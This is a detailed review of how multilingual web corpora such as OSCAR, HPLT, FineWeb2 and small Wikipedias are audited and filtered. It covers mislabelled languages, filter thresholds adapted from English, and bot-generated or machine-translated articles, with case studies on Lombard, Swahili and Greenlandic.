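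Other wrong codes came from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia in Alemannic, a group of German dialects spoken in Switzerland and nearby, uses a code that officially belongs to Tosk Albanian. OSCAR copied the code, so anyone who looks for Tosk Albanian in that corpus gets Alemannic.

A developer who counts the codes in JW300 would wrongly conclude that it covers dozens of sign languages. Kreutzer and colleagues call this kind of error "representation washing". When a corpus lists a hundred languages, researchers may believe that the small ones are now well served and turn to other problems, even though the text under those labels is useless. Test sets built from such text may make models look better than they are. Conversely, when a model trained on noise performs badly, researchers may conclude that the language is too hard or still has too little data.

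Kreutzer and colleagues found misleading labels but did not measure how often they affect researchers' choices, so that effect is a plausible guess. The precautions they recommend take little effort either way. They ask developers not to release corpora with almost no text in the stated language, and to publish a quality score and a list of known faults for each language they do release.

### What people can see without knowing the language

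For some languages the audit had no proficient speaker, so volunteers searched the web for a sentence from the corpus and often found the page it came from, with a language code in the address or a headline naming the language. In paired text, they looked for numbers that differed between the two sides. Rejecting a corpus that was entirely in the wrong language took less than two minutes, while checking well-formed text in an unfamiliar language could take two hours.

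To test these labels, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers relabel some samples that proficient speakers had already labeled. On OSCAR, the two sets of labels matched on 98% of lines. On CCAligned, where the readers also had to judge translations, the labels matched on 66% of lines with all six categories and on 79% when the only choice was between correct and bad. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people can produce good labels without being proficient in a language.

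The CCAligned figures give weaker support than they seem to, because many of the samples were nearly all bad:

| CCAligned sample | Correct, according to the speaker | Non-speaker's agreement | Agreement from rejecting every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 6% | 96% | 94% |
| Javanese | 5% | 92% | 95% |
| Italian | 36% | 69% | 64% |
| Turkish | 45% | 64% | 55% |
| Spanish | 58% | 91% | 42% |

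The non-speaker who judged the Javanese sample agreed with the speaker less often than if they had rejected every line unread. In the Italian and Turkish samples, which mixed good and bad pairs, the non-speakers did only slightly better than blanket rejection. They did better in Spanish, perhaps because many people in language research know some of it. Non-speakers are therefore useful for finding corpora that are mostly junk, but much less reliable at sorting good lines from bad in a mixed corpus.

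The labels also had no category for text that was in the right language but that no native speaker would write, and volunteers did not know what to do with sentences in a neighbouring dialect. Judging either kind of text requires someone who knows the language well. A newer option is *agentic auditing*, in which an AI system reads the text. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) explores this approach on Slovak text.

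### HPLT's inspections of its own data

Some developers now read samples of their own corpora and publish the results. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) introduced HPLT v2, a corpus of text in 193 languages and the predecessor of HPLT 3.0. They read extracts from 200 documents in each of 21 languages they spoke, except Russian, for which they read extracts from 600. In 18 of these languages, at least 97% of the documents were in the right language. The exceptions were Norwegian Nynorsk at 93%, Scottish Gaelic at 89% and Asturian, a language of northern Spain, at 69%. Most of the wrong-language text in the Asturian corpus was in Spanish or in other minority languages of Spain.

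For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true share probably lies given the size of the sample. Between 66% and 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The range was 19–31% for Asturian and 4–11% for Yoruba. For Asturian in HPLT v2, it had been 25–38%. Because the two Asturian ranges overlap, the inspections don't establish whether the newer corpus is better.

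Burchell and colleagues drew 50 documents per language from each of four groups of crawls. That was too few to compare the groups within one language, but across all 21 languages, text from Common Crawl's 2017–2020 crawls was about half as likely to look unnatural as text from its older crawls or from the Internet Archive. The researchers think this is because in 2017 Common Crawl changed how it ranks sites, which steers its crawler away from spam.

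Readers differ on what counts as unnatural. One reader of Czech in HPLT 3.0 marked 34% of documents as unnatural, while another marked 1%. Readers disagree less about which language a text is in, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found few conflicting labels in CommonLID.

Both HPLT inspections covered only languages the project could find readers for, and most of these are large. Yoruba is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa in either set. The inspections left out nearly nine tenths of the languages in HPLT 3.0, including Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland.

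### Lombard in 2026

Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, used the 2021 method to audit the Lombard text in newer and older corpora. The title is a Lombard saying that means "who's born from the log smells of wood", which they compare to "garbage in, garbage out". A native speaker of an Eastern Lombard variety labelled 100 examples from each corpus. In this table, NLLB, WikiMatrix and the version of OLDI Seed shown all pair Lombard with English. OLDI Seed is a small collection of human translations.

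| Corpus | Size (examples) | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| NLLB | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| WikiMatrix | 10,435 | 25% | 6% | 69% |
| OLDI Seed | 6,193 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Much of the wrong text in HPLT 3.0 was in related languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. The wrong text in Glot500 was often Romanian car advertisements. Almost all of CulturaX's Lombard was short Wikipedia entries about towns and stations, generated by bots from templates. The reader accepted the first example of each template and marked the repeats as boilerplate.

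The 2021 audit counted boilerplate as correct, whereas Signoroni and Rychlý did not count it as usable. By the 2021 standard, the CulturaX sample would be 100% correct and the Glot500 sample 68%. HPLT 3.0 would score 13%, so its result is poor under either definition.

WikiMatrix appears in both audits. The 2021 volunteers found 13% of its Lombard pairs correct, and the 2026 figure was 31% by the same standard. Sampling error alone can't explain a gap that wide, but the gap doesn't show that web corpora have improved, because WikiMatrix is an old corpus. The audits also used releases of different sizes, with 43,790 pairs in 2021 and 10,435 in 2026, so the smaller one may have left out more bad matches. The readers may also have judged the pairs differently.

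Clean text can still be unrepresentative. Lombard has no single accepted spelling, and writers follow several systems that largely match the regional varieties. Signoroni and Rychlý classified the spelling in the training corpora and found mostly Western systems. OLDI Seed, the cleanest of these corpora, had no examples in the Eastern systems. A model trained on it would learn good Lombard, but not the Eastern kind that people write in Brescia or Bergamo.

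The Lombard results show that very bad corpora are still in circulation under the names of recent, well-regarded projects, but not that web corpora have failed to improve overall. For most large languages, the HPLT inspections found nearly all the text to be in the right language, but so did the 2021 audit. For smaller languages, the audits do not establish whether the newer corpora are better. One reader judged old and new corpora by the same rules, but only for Lombard, and the scores are hard to compare. WikiMatrix, the older corpus, consists of sentence pairs, which can also fail because the sentences are badly matched, while the newer HPLT 3.0, Glot500 and CulturaX have no pairs.

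### How far a small sample can go

For a random sample of *n* lines in which a share *p* is good, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 lines, that is about 6 percentage points for HPLT 3.0's 12% and 10 for Glot500's 45%. A sample of this size is easily large enough to show that Glot500 has the higher share of usable Lombard.

The sample is too small to show which corpus has more usable Lombard in total. HPLT 3.0 is nearly five times as large as Glot500, so its estimated range is about 90,000 to 300,000 usable examples, compared with 120,000 to 190,000 in Glot500. The share of usable examples may matter more to a developer, because good examples are of little use if no tool can separate them from the noise. Signoroni and Rychlý call the HPLT data arguably unusable for that reason.

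A corpus may contain good lines even if a sample has none. If 3% of its lines were good, about 5% of 100-line samples would still contain none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 5.6 million pairs of Latin-script Arabic in CCAligned could therefore include up to about 170,000 correct ones. A fault that affects 0.5% of lines will likewise be absent from about 61% of 100-line samples, but could affect 250 million tokens in a corpus of 50 billion.

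Some faults, such as duplication, do not show up when people read documents one at a time. *SomaliWeb v1* reports that 17.3% of HPLT v2's "cleaned" Somali data consists of exact duplicates. Nobody had inspected the Somali data, but a reader who sampled 200 of its nearly one million documents would almost never have seen the same document twice. Someone who doesn't know Somali can use a program to count exact copies in the whole corpus.

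These audits also measure only precision. The speakers read only text that passed the filters, so they cannot tell how much good text the filters removed. A corpus of 39 flawless sentences would pass any of these audits. To estimate recall, speakers would also have to read samples of the discarded pages.

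## FineWeb2: one set of filter rules adapted to a thousand languages

Rule-based filters can remove well-written pages in other languages even when the language identifier recognises the language, because the filters mostly use limits that developers chose for English. For their 2025 corpus, FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept most of the English tests but reset many of the limits automatically for more than a thousand languages.

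### English rules on other languages

Many of the tests go back to the training data of Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. *FLUX* (2026), an English pipeline, still applies them in much the same form. A document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, the average word length must be 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of the words must be alphabetic. It also needs at least two stop words, words so common that almost any ordinary text includes them. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites filled with machine-generated text, lists eight for English: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". English prose passes these tests easily, while price lists and garbled characters tend to fail at least one.

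Greenlandic prose could fail the word-length test. In Greenlandic and related languages, a word consists of one stem followed by many suffixes and can express a whole sentence, according to the popular science site Serious Science. As an invented example, suppose an English news article has 900 words and 4,500 letters, and its Greenlandic translation has 400 words and 4,800 letters. The English words average 5 letters and the Greenlandic words 12, so an upper limit of 10 would remove only the translation. A 100-word English notice might need only 45 words in Greenlandic, which would also put it below the 50-word minimum.

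Limits chosen for another language can be just as wrong for English. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, accepts text whose words average 4.8 to 7.3 characters. English prose averages about five, so the lower limit would probably remove some good English text.

Word counts and word lengths also depend on knowing where words end. Thai, Khmer, Chinese and Japanese writers do not put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces will treat a whole Thai clause as one word, so a long article may seem to contain only a few dozen words. Penedo and colleagues therefore collected word-splitting programs for individual languages. Where none existed, they used one from a related language, based on the family trees in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Sicilian and Neapolitan, for example, use the Italian splitter. If a language had no suitable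 relative and its script was neither Latin nor Cyrillic, they used the splitter of the best-resourced language in the same script.

Borrowing another language's word splitter probably works well for Sicilian, which puts spaces between words. It is riskier for a small language written without spaces, because the splitter has to find word boundaries using the vocabulary of a different language. Penedo and colleagues do not report how often borrowed splitters make mistakes.

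The English stop-word test would reject almost every page in Hausa or Tamil. Developers can write a new stop-word list by hand for a single language. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, uses the Gopher tests with a fixed list of Portuguese words. Penedo and colleagues needed an automatic method to cover a thousand languages. They took the words whose frequency in a language's Wikipedia exceeded a set threshold, and lowered the threshold if fewer than eight words qualified. A page had to contain at least two of the selected words.

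This method failed at first for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. The pipeline had collected two terabytes of supposedly Dagbani text, most of it English and German, and the stop-word test removed very little of it. The stop-word list had been built automatically from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many English articles to translate later, so it was full of English words. Penedo and colleagues removed the Wikipedia's reference sections, the articles in an unexpected script and those that their language identifier confidently labelled as English. With stop words from the cleaned Wikipedia, the test removed more than 99% of the collected text.

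Punctuation rules cause similar losses. The pipeline for C4, Google's English corpus, removes every line that does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. Chinese and Hindi use different full stops, and Thai writers generally end sentences without any mark. Informal Arabic text also often lacks final punctuation, so *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) accepted Arabic pages with none. Some pipelines reject a whole document if more than half of its lines fail the test. *DeGenTWeb* drops that rule even for English, because footers and other boilerplate caused the rule to remove many valid texts.

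According to the *FineWeb 2* documentation, Hugging Face's developers left out the C4 rules because the rules seemed to make models worse in the multilingual setting. They kept a milder test that limits the share of lines without final punctuation, and set the limit separately for each language.

### Blocklists of offensive words

Some developers also remove every page that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. The C4 pipeline did this with a list originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list contains slurs, but also words such as "sex", and a single occurrence is enough to remove a page, so the filter removes pages about sexual health along with pornographic ones. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and of text about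 LGBTQ+ identities.

A word on the English list may be harmless in another language. "Sex" means "six" in Swedish, so the list would remove Swedish recipes and football reports. A translated list would avoid that mistake, but making one would require knowing which words are offensive in each language, and in which contexts.

Penedo and colleagues instead remove adult content with a blocklist of web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a similar approach for a later version of OSCAR, using a list that schools use to control internet access, with about 3.7 million entries for adult content. Filtering by address does not penalise a dialect for its vocabulary, but it misses unlisted sites. Because the list used for OSCAR includes some social networks, it can flag innocent pages written by their users.

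### A confidence cut-off for each language

Penedo and colleagues made most of their design choices by training small models. The nine test languages were Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each choice, they trained models of 1.46 billion parameters, each on a single language, that differed only in how the data was processed. They then compared the models' scores on reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common-sense reasoning.

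FineWeb2 tested 197 benchmarks and kept the 84 on which small models improved steadily, beat chance and gave stable results. It then rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. On four-choice questions, where guessing would get 25% right, a model that answers 40% correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%.

One choice was the confidence cut-off for the language identifier. After training models at different cut-offs, the researchers looked for a formula that would give good values for all the other languages without further training. They settled on:

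cut-off = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The formula uses the median and standard deviation of the confidence scores of all pages labelled as that language. With a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.20, for example, the cut-off is 0.75. The formula gave a cut-off in or very near the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages. It was too strict for Hindi (0.68, when the best range was 0.48 to 0.56) and too lenient for Chinese (0.74, when the best range was 0.90 to 0.94).

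For Swahili the formula gives a cut-off of 0.3, which is low but still removes almost 65% of the pages. Half of the pages labelled Swahili had a confidence below 0.186 and 30% had one above 0.544, so only about a fifth lay in between. Any cut-off in that middle range removes the large low-confidence group and keeps the high-confidence one. The model trained on all the pages scored 8.8%, while those trained with cut-offs of 0.186 and 0.3 both scored 10.9%. A cut-off of 0.544, which removed 70% of the pages, gave the best score, 11.6%. That 0.7-point advantage may be noise, since the score also fell by a full point when the share of pages removed rose from 5% to 10%.

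Most of the low-scoring pages were probably not Swahili, or were hardly language at all, so the 65% does not mean that the filter discarded two thirds of the good text. But no Swahili speaker checked the discarded pages, and the benchmark scores are only indirect evidence.

The formula also doesn't give Swahili its own cut-off. Half the Swahili pages score below 0.186, so the median minus the standard deviation is lower still, and the cut-off is the fixed minimum of 0.3. Any other language with such low scores gets the same cut-off, whether or not it suits that language.

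### Limits taken from each language's own text

For the rule-based filters, Penedo and colleagues compared several ways of converting an English limit into one for another language. The table applies them to average word length, again with invented figures. English pages have a mean and median of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 1, and the upper limit of 10 removes 1% of them. Greenlandic pages have a mean and median of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.

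| Method | How it sets the limit | Greenlandic limit |
|---|---|---|
| English | Keeps the English value | 10 |
| Standard deviations | Same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English | 22 |
| Ratio of medians | Multiplies the English limit by the ratio of the two medians | 24 |
| Same share | Removes the same share of text as the limit removes in English | The length that 1% of pages exceed |
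| Fixed tail | Removes 10% of a reference text | The length that 10% of pages exceed |

Every method except keeping the English limits unchanged needs statistics from text in the language, and the researchers tried both Wikipedia and the unfiltered web pages as sources. They divided the tests into three groups and dropped any combination that removed nothing, or in which a single test removed more than 75% of the text in one of the nine languages. This eliminated the unchanged English limits in two of the three groups. Dropping these combinations left 23 set-ups, counting the unfiltered ones. The researchers trained a model for each set-up in each of the nine languages, 207 in total, on 29 billion tokens each.

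The best method differed across the three groups of filters. For word length and the share of non-alphabetic words, it was to remove the same share as in English, measured on Wikipedia. For line-end punctuation and the number of line breaks per word, it was the fixed 10% tail method, also measured on Wikipedia. For repeated lines and phrases, it was the standard deviation method, measured on web pages, though even the English limits worked fairly well there.

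Unfiltered text had the worst average rank in all three groups, which is strong evidence for filtering. Support for each particular method is weaker. In the word-length group, the best method had an average rank of 3.2 out of 8 and the runner-up 3.9, a gap that could close if a few results in the nine languages changed.

The researchers then trained models for longer, on 350 billion tokens, and published scores for each step in six of the languages. Filtering raised scores in all six, by between 0.9 points in Thai and 3.9 in French. The six do not include Hindi, Telugu or Swahili, so these results provide little evidence about lower-resourced languages.

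Penedo and colleagues also used the filters to decide how often each page should appear in the training data. During deduplication, they recorded how many copies each page had. In French, pages with no copies and pages with very many copies failed the filters most often. The researchers therefore repeated pages up to ten times if pages with a similar number of copies had a low failure rate, and included the rest once. This raised the scores in the same six languages by a further 1.0 to 1.8 points. However, if the filters misjudge a kind of text, the error also affects how often the surviving pages appear.

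Some limits, such as the minimum of 50 words per page, stayed the same for every language, so the 45-word Greenlandic notice would fail in FineWeb2 too, although its long words might now pass. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had selected their own rules for the earlier English corpus from more than fifty candidates. They created no rules for individual languages in FineWeb2, so no rule would target a fault found only in Amharic pages, for instance.

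The choice of Wikipedia as the reference text also affects what the filters remove. Each limit in the punctuation group removes about a tenth of Wikipedia, but together the limits removed an average of 40% of the web text across the nine languages. Much of that was probably menus and lists, but forum posts, song lyrics and chat can also have short lines and little punctuation, and would fail the same tests.

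For languages without a Wikipedia, the filter limits come from GlotLID's training text, which is entirely religious for most of the smallest languages. The filters could therefore remove pages laid out differently from scripture, which would increase the Bible's share of the remaining text. Penedo and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

### Word lists for contaminated languages

Rule-based filters cannot remove well-written text in the wrong language, and such text makes up a larger share of the corpus for languages that are rarer on the web. Penedo and colleagues therefore added a final filter that uses lists of each language's distinctive words. Inspired by the Google team's word lists, they compiled their own from GlotLID's training text. A word went on a language's list if more than 85% of its occurrences in the whole text were in that language.

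FineWeb2 first used the lists of distinctive words to decide which languages to filter. For each of about 1,900 languages, it took 10,000 random documents and measured the share that contained no listed word. This share exceeded 10% in roughly a third of the languages, and FineWeb2 removed the documents without a listed word only in those languages.

The filter was too strict for languages such as Nigerian Pidgin, which has few words that never appear in English. The researchers therefore restored rejected pages whose web addresses contained a term connected with the language. For Pidgin, these terms included "pidgin", "naija" and the language code "pcm", which recovered pages from the BBC's Pidgin service and the Pidgin Wikipedia. But the list also included "nigeria" and the Nigerian web domain ".ng", so it would also restore an English article from a Nigerian newspaper if the identifier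 had mislabelled the article as Pidgin. The researchers did not report any check by Pidgin speakers.

For FineWeb2, native speakers checked three other languages: Bavarian, Moroccan Arabic and Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran. For each language, they labelled 2,000 random documents as being in that language or not. Recall here means the share of the sample's correct-language documents that the filter kept.

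| Language | Right documents in the sample | Precision before | Precision after | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 42 | 2.10% | 27.21% | 95.24% |
| Bavarian | 1,389 | 69.45% | 94.90% | 97.77% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 35 | 1.75% | 4.14% | 88.57% |

For Bavarian, the filter removed most of the wrong documents and very little else. It also helped Gilaki a lot, but nearly three quarters of the remaining documents were still in other languages. It barely helped Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which does not represent Moroccan Arabic well, so the word list was probably poor too. They could have required several distinctive words instead of one, but this would have needed tuning by hand and might have reduced recall.

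The recall figures look high partly because they leave out Gilaki or Moroccan Arabic pages that the language identifier had mislabeled or earlier filters had removed. The figures for these two languages also depend on very few documents. The filter lost two of the 42 in Gilaki and four of the 35 in Moroccan Arabic.

FineWeb2 labels 2.37 million documents as Moroccan Arabic, and their total file size is slightly larger than that of its Afrikaans documents. If the checked sample is representative, fewer than 100,000 of them are actually in Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German from before 1500. That is nearly as many as it lists for Swahili, and most of them are almost certainly mislabelled.

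### How FineWeb2 compares with other corpora

To test the whole pipeline, Penedo and colleagues trained models on FineWeb2 and on earlier multilingual corpora. They added five languages that had played no part in the design: German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. FineWeb2 gave better models than the other multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages. In the five new ones, it came first in three:

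| Language | Unfiltered Common Crawl | CulturaX | HPLT v2 | FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.9% | 16.4% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Indonesian | 17.9% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Italian | 13.7% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| Japanese | 16.1% | 18.0% | 13.6% | 21.8% |
| Vietnamese | 17.1% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 21.1% |

The German result is practically a tie, while HPLT v2 has a clear lead in Indonesian. FineWeb2 beat unfiltered text in all five languages, which is good evidence that its adapted rules work beyond the languages used to choose them. The model trained on HPLT v2's Japanese text did worse than the one trained on unfiltered pages. The comparison covers whole pipelines, so it does not show which step was responsible.

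Corpora built for a single language, often by native speakers, sometimes beat FineWeb2. In Arabic, Alrashed and Orabona found that the strongest single source was ArabicWeb24, a corpus with its own Arabic pipeline. When they merged seven Arabic corpora and removed duplicates, 93.8% of ArabicWeb24's documents remained, compared with 56.0% of FineWeb2's. They take this as a sign that ArabicWeb24 kept good text that other pipelines discard. The comparison is not conclusive, because their program kept whichever copy it processed first, so a corpus processed earlier would lose fewer documents.

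Alrashed and Orabona argue that FineWeb2's rules are still English in structure, even with new limits. Their alternative keeps a document only if at least two existing corpora contain it, on the theory that separate pipelines are unlikely to make the same mistake. Their Turkish corpus gave results 5.5% better than FineWeb2's. They also applied their own rules for Turkish before comparing sources, so agreement between corpora may not explain all of the improvement. If several pipelines share a rule that rejects valid text, they will all leave it out. The method is also of little use for languages that appear in only one or two corpora.

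Developers who know a language well may prefer to filter FineWeb2 again. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, describes the language-specific filtering of Latvian in corpora such as FineWeb2 as shallow. Znotins trained a simple statistical model on a balanced collection of modern Latvian and discarded documents to which it assigned a low probability. Filtering and deduplication reduced the combined sources from about 12.8 billion words, 5.4 billion of them from FineWeb2, to 6.4 billion. Many of the lost words were probably duplicates, because two of the sources, FineWeb2 and HPLT v2, draw on Common Crawl. This approach needs a good collection of text to start from, which most lower-resourced languages lack.

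### The languages without a test

Penedo and colleagues tested only 14 languages, although FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. They classed only two of their nine design languages, Swahili and Telugu, as having few resources. They say they did not test more languages because of limited computing power, a lack of suitable benchmarks and corpora that were too small. They found 15 usable benchmarks for Arabic, but only seven for Swahili and five for Telugu.

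The Swahili corpus has 570 million words, or roughly a billion tokens, so a training run of 29 billion tokens would repeat it nearly thirty times. About 640 of the combinations have 100 documents or fewer, far too few to train such a model. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which treats data cleaning as anomaly detection, also describes FineWeb2's tuning as computationally intensive, though much of that computation went into the experiments rather than applying the resulting formulas.

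Bible and Wikipedia pages dominate 70% of the combinations, so a benchmark score for these small corpora would be little guide to ordinary writing. The Bible accounts for most of that. Penedo and colleagues counted 39 Bible-related sites, including those of missionary organisations and Jehovah's Witnesses. Speakers could read a corpus of 100 documents in full, but the researchers publish precision figures from speakers for only three languages.

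## Machine-made text that passes the filters: small Wikipedias and the Slovak web

Suppose someone takes ten good news articles in Slovak, cuts them into sentences and shuffles the sentences into ten new pages. The pages make no sense, but a typical pipeline would accept them. The character sequences within each sentence are unchanged, so a language identifier still labels the pages as Slovak. Filters that check word lengths, stop words and final punctuation pass them because shuffling doesn't change these features. Deduplication misses them because each new page shares only about a tenth of its sentences with any one original.

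Programs now produce large amounts of text like this. In small Wikipedias, it comes mainly from bots that fill templates with facts from a database, and from people who paste in machine translations they cannot check. On the open web, spammers also combine scraped text to attract visitors from search engines.

### Articles written by bots

*Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) recounts that the first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results. Programs have since generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality.

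*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) audited every Wikipedia edition except the English one. It cites estimates by Alshahrani and colleagues that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano and 90% of those in Waray, both languages of the Philippines. The estimates are based on account registrations and other metadata. The Cebuano edition has 6.1 million articles, more than the Swedish, Dutch or Vietnamese editions.

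Three articles in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, are examples of template text. They describe three regions of the country in the same sentences, changing little more than the name, population, number of households and area. The articles may well be accurate, and they are in Pangasinan, but a model trained on thousands like them would learn a few sentence patterns and many numbers.

Tatariya and colleagues could not find speakers to read some 65 million articles in more than 340 languages. Instead, they treated each Wikipedia as noisy web text and measured how much of it survived three cleaning steps:

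| Step | What it removes | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script filter | Characters from scripts the language does not use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact deduplication | Articles with identical text | 1% | 0.16% |
| MinHash | Articles more than 85% similar to another | 28.33% | 8.18% |

The script filter caught an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly a copy of the English one. Exact deduplication removed almost 60% of the 33,819 Yorùbá articles, many of which contained only the word for "reference". In Dagbani, 48 articles about different places had the same text. MinHash removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese and 47% of the Swedish. Editions with a higher estimated share of bot articles tended to lose more to MinHash, with a correlation of 0.63.

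The researchers checked scripts instead of running a language identifier because most identifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages are trained on Wikipedia. An identifier trained on a contaminated edition is unreliable at detecting that contamination. However, a script filter cannot detect English text in an edition that also uses the Latin alphabet. When the researchers tried an identifier that detected only English, it removed too much text in creoles and pidgins, including Nigerian Pidgin.

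They then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text remained. The amount of data available in a language did not reliably predict its tier. The top tier included 113 of the least-resourced languages, while Swedish and Basque were in the third tier and Cebuano in the fourth. A place in the top tier doesn't guarantee good text, because an edition full of unintelligible translations would also lose almost nothing as long as each article was unique and in the right script.

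### Machine translation and the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Bad translations are harder to detect than copies. Alabi and colleagues found in 2020 that non-native speakers seemed to have written much of the Yorùbá and Twi Wikipedias, leaving out accents and other marks that readers need, according to Tatariya and colleagues. Lent and colleagues found that speakers of creole languages often could not understand sentences from the Wikipedias in their own languages. Someone who doesn't know a language can produce an article in minutes with a translation program, and only a speaker can identify its errors.

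On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) explains the decision. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it. The committee decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

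The committee also cited the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Machine translation was one of several causes of the closure, though it did more damage because nobody else was there to clean it up.

More active communities can catch such errors, but it takes work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports on OKA, an organisation that pays translators a monthly stipend and uses language models to automate most of their work. One draft, about a French noble family, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it did not mention the family. Even a fluent reader could miss this kind of error without checking the source.

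*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) examined Wikipedia articles in 20 languages on 150 concepts, including chemical elements, religious terms and political ideas. The Swahili edition had usable articles on 106 of the concepts, and 44 of those (41.5%) were flagged as bot-made or translated. The share was 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and at most 7% in most European editions.

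Chen flagged an article if someone had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if its creator's username ended in "bot", or if most of its recent editors had such usernames. The flags therefore indicate how an article began, and a careful editor may have corrected the translation since. They also miss translations that people pasted in from other programs. The 150 concepts are not a random sample of Wikipedia, and may be the sort of general topic editors are most likely to translate from a larger edition. The 41.5% therefore can't be applied to the whole Swahili Wikipedia, and it doesn't measure how much of the text is bad.

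### What removing template text does to models

Tatariya and colleagues also tested whether models learn anything useful from the articles that the filters removed. For each of 50 languages, they trained one small model on the full Wikipedia and another on the cleaned version, then had both sort sentences by topic. In most languages, the two models' scores differed by less than 0.05. The Cebuano model did 12% better after cleaning, even though filtering had removed most of its training articles.

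The model for Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, got worse, scoring 0.12 lower. Removing near-copies left Cebuano with about 1.2 million articles but cut Acehnese from 13,000 to about 6,000. With so little text available, even repetitive articles seem to have helped the model.

As a control, the researchers also trained models on random selections of articles from each Wikipedia, matched in size to its cleaned version. These models generally scored lower than those trained on the cleaned versions, especially in the three lower tiers. This is good evidence that the removed articles were less useful for training than the ones that stayed.

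In a second experiment, they continued training the multilingual model XLM-R on Wikipedias in languages it had not seen before. Most languages outside the top tier now did better with the cleaned text, with Acehnese gaining 0.08. On a reading comprehension test, cleaning helped in all languages but one. A model already trained on other languages probably needs less text in each new one, so fewer articles can be enough if they are better.

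Cleaning had little effect in a third experiment, in which a single model learned from the 100 largest Wikipedias. It mostly helped editions in the lower tiers on reading comprehension, but slightly reduced scores on a test of logical inference in all but two languages.

These models classify text and answer questions about it but do not write it, so the experiments show little about the quality of generated Cebuano or Acehnese. The experiments also test the effect of templated text more than that of machine translation, because the filters removed mainly near-copies, and a unique article in nonsensical Greenlandic would have been in both training sets.

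### From bad articles to worse translations

Bad Wikipedia articles could in theory lead to more bad articles. A translation system trained on them would produce worse translations, someone could paste those into Wikipedia as new articles, and the next system would be trained on those too.

Parts of this loop are well documented. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and training data for small languages depends on it heavily, as the make-up of FineWeb2 shows. People also add machine translations to Wikipedia, as the Greenlandic decision and the tags on Swahili articles show. Some evidence suggests that bad articles make models worse, but the experiments with Cebuano and other languages mainly tested articles generated from templates.

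The remaining step, that translation programs produce nonsense because they learned from earlier bad articles, is an inference. The Greenlandic programs may have failed simply because there was too little Greenlandic text of any kind to learn from. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training one translation system with the bad articles and another without them, then asking speakers to compare the results. If the loop exists, it should be strongest in languages where Wikipedia supplies most of the text.

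### Filters that learn from the same articles

Bad articles can also affect which web pages reach a corpus, because developers often use Wikipedia as their example of good text. FineWeb2, for instance, takes its stop words and many of its filter thresholds from each language's Wikipedia.

Suppose a filter is meant to remove pages where unusually few lines end in punctuation, and its limit is set so that a tenth of Wikipedia would fail. If 60 of every 100 articles contain a single word and no full stop, as could happen in an edition like the Yorùbá one, the lowest tenth all score zero. The limit is then zero, so the filter removes nothing.

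Template articles can push the limit in the opposite direction. Tatariya and colleagues found that Cebuano articles score high on final punctuation because bots wrote most of them. If nearly every line in the reference text ends with a full stop, a limit based on it will be strict, and the filter will be more likely to keep pages that look like bot articles than informal pages that people wrote.

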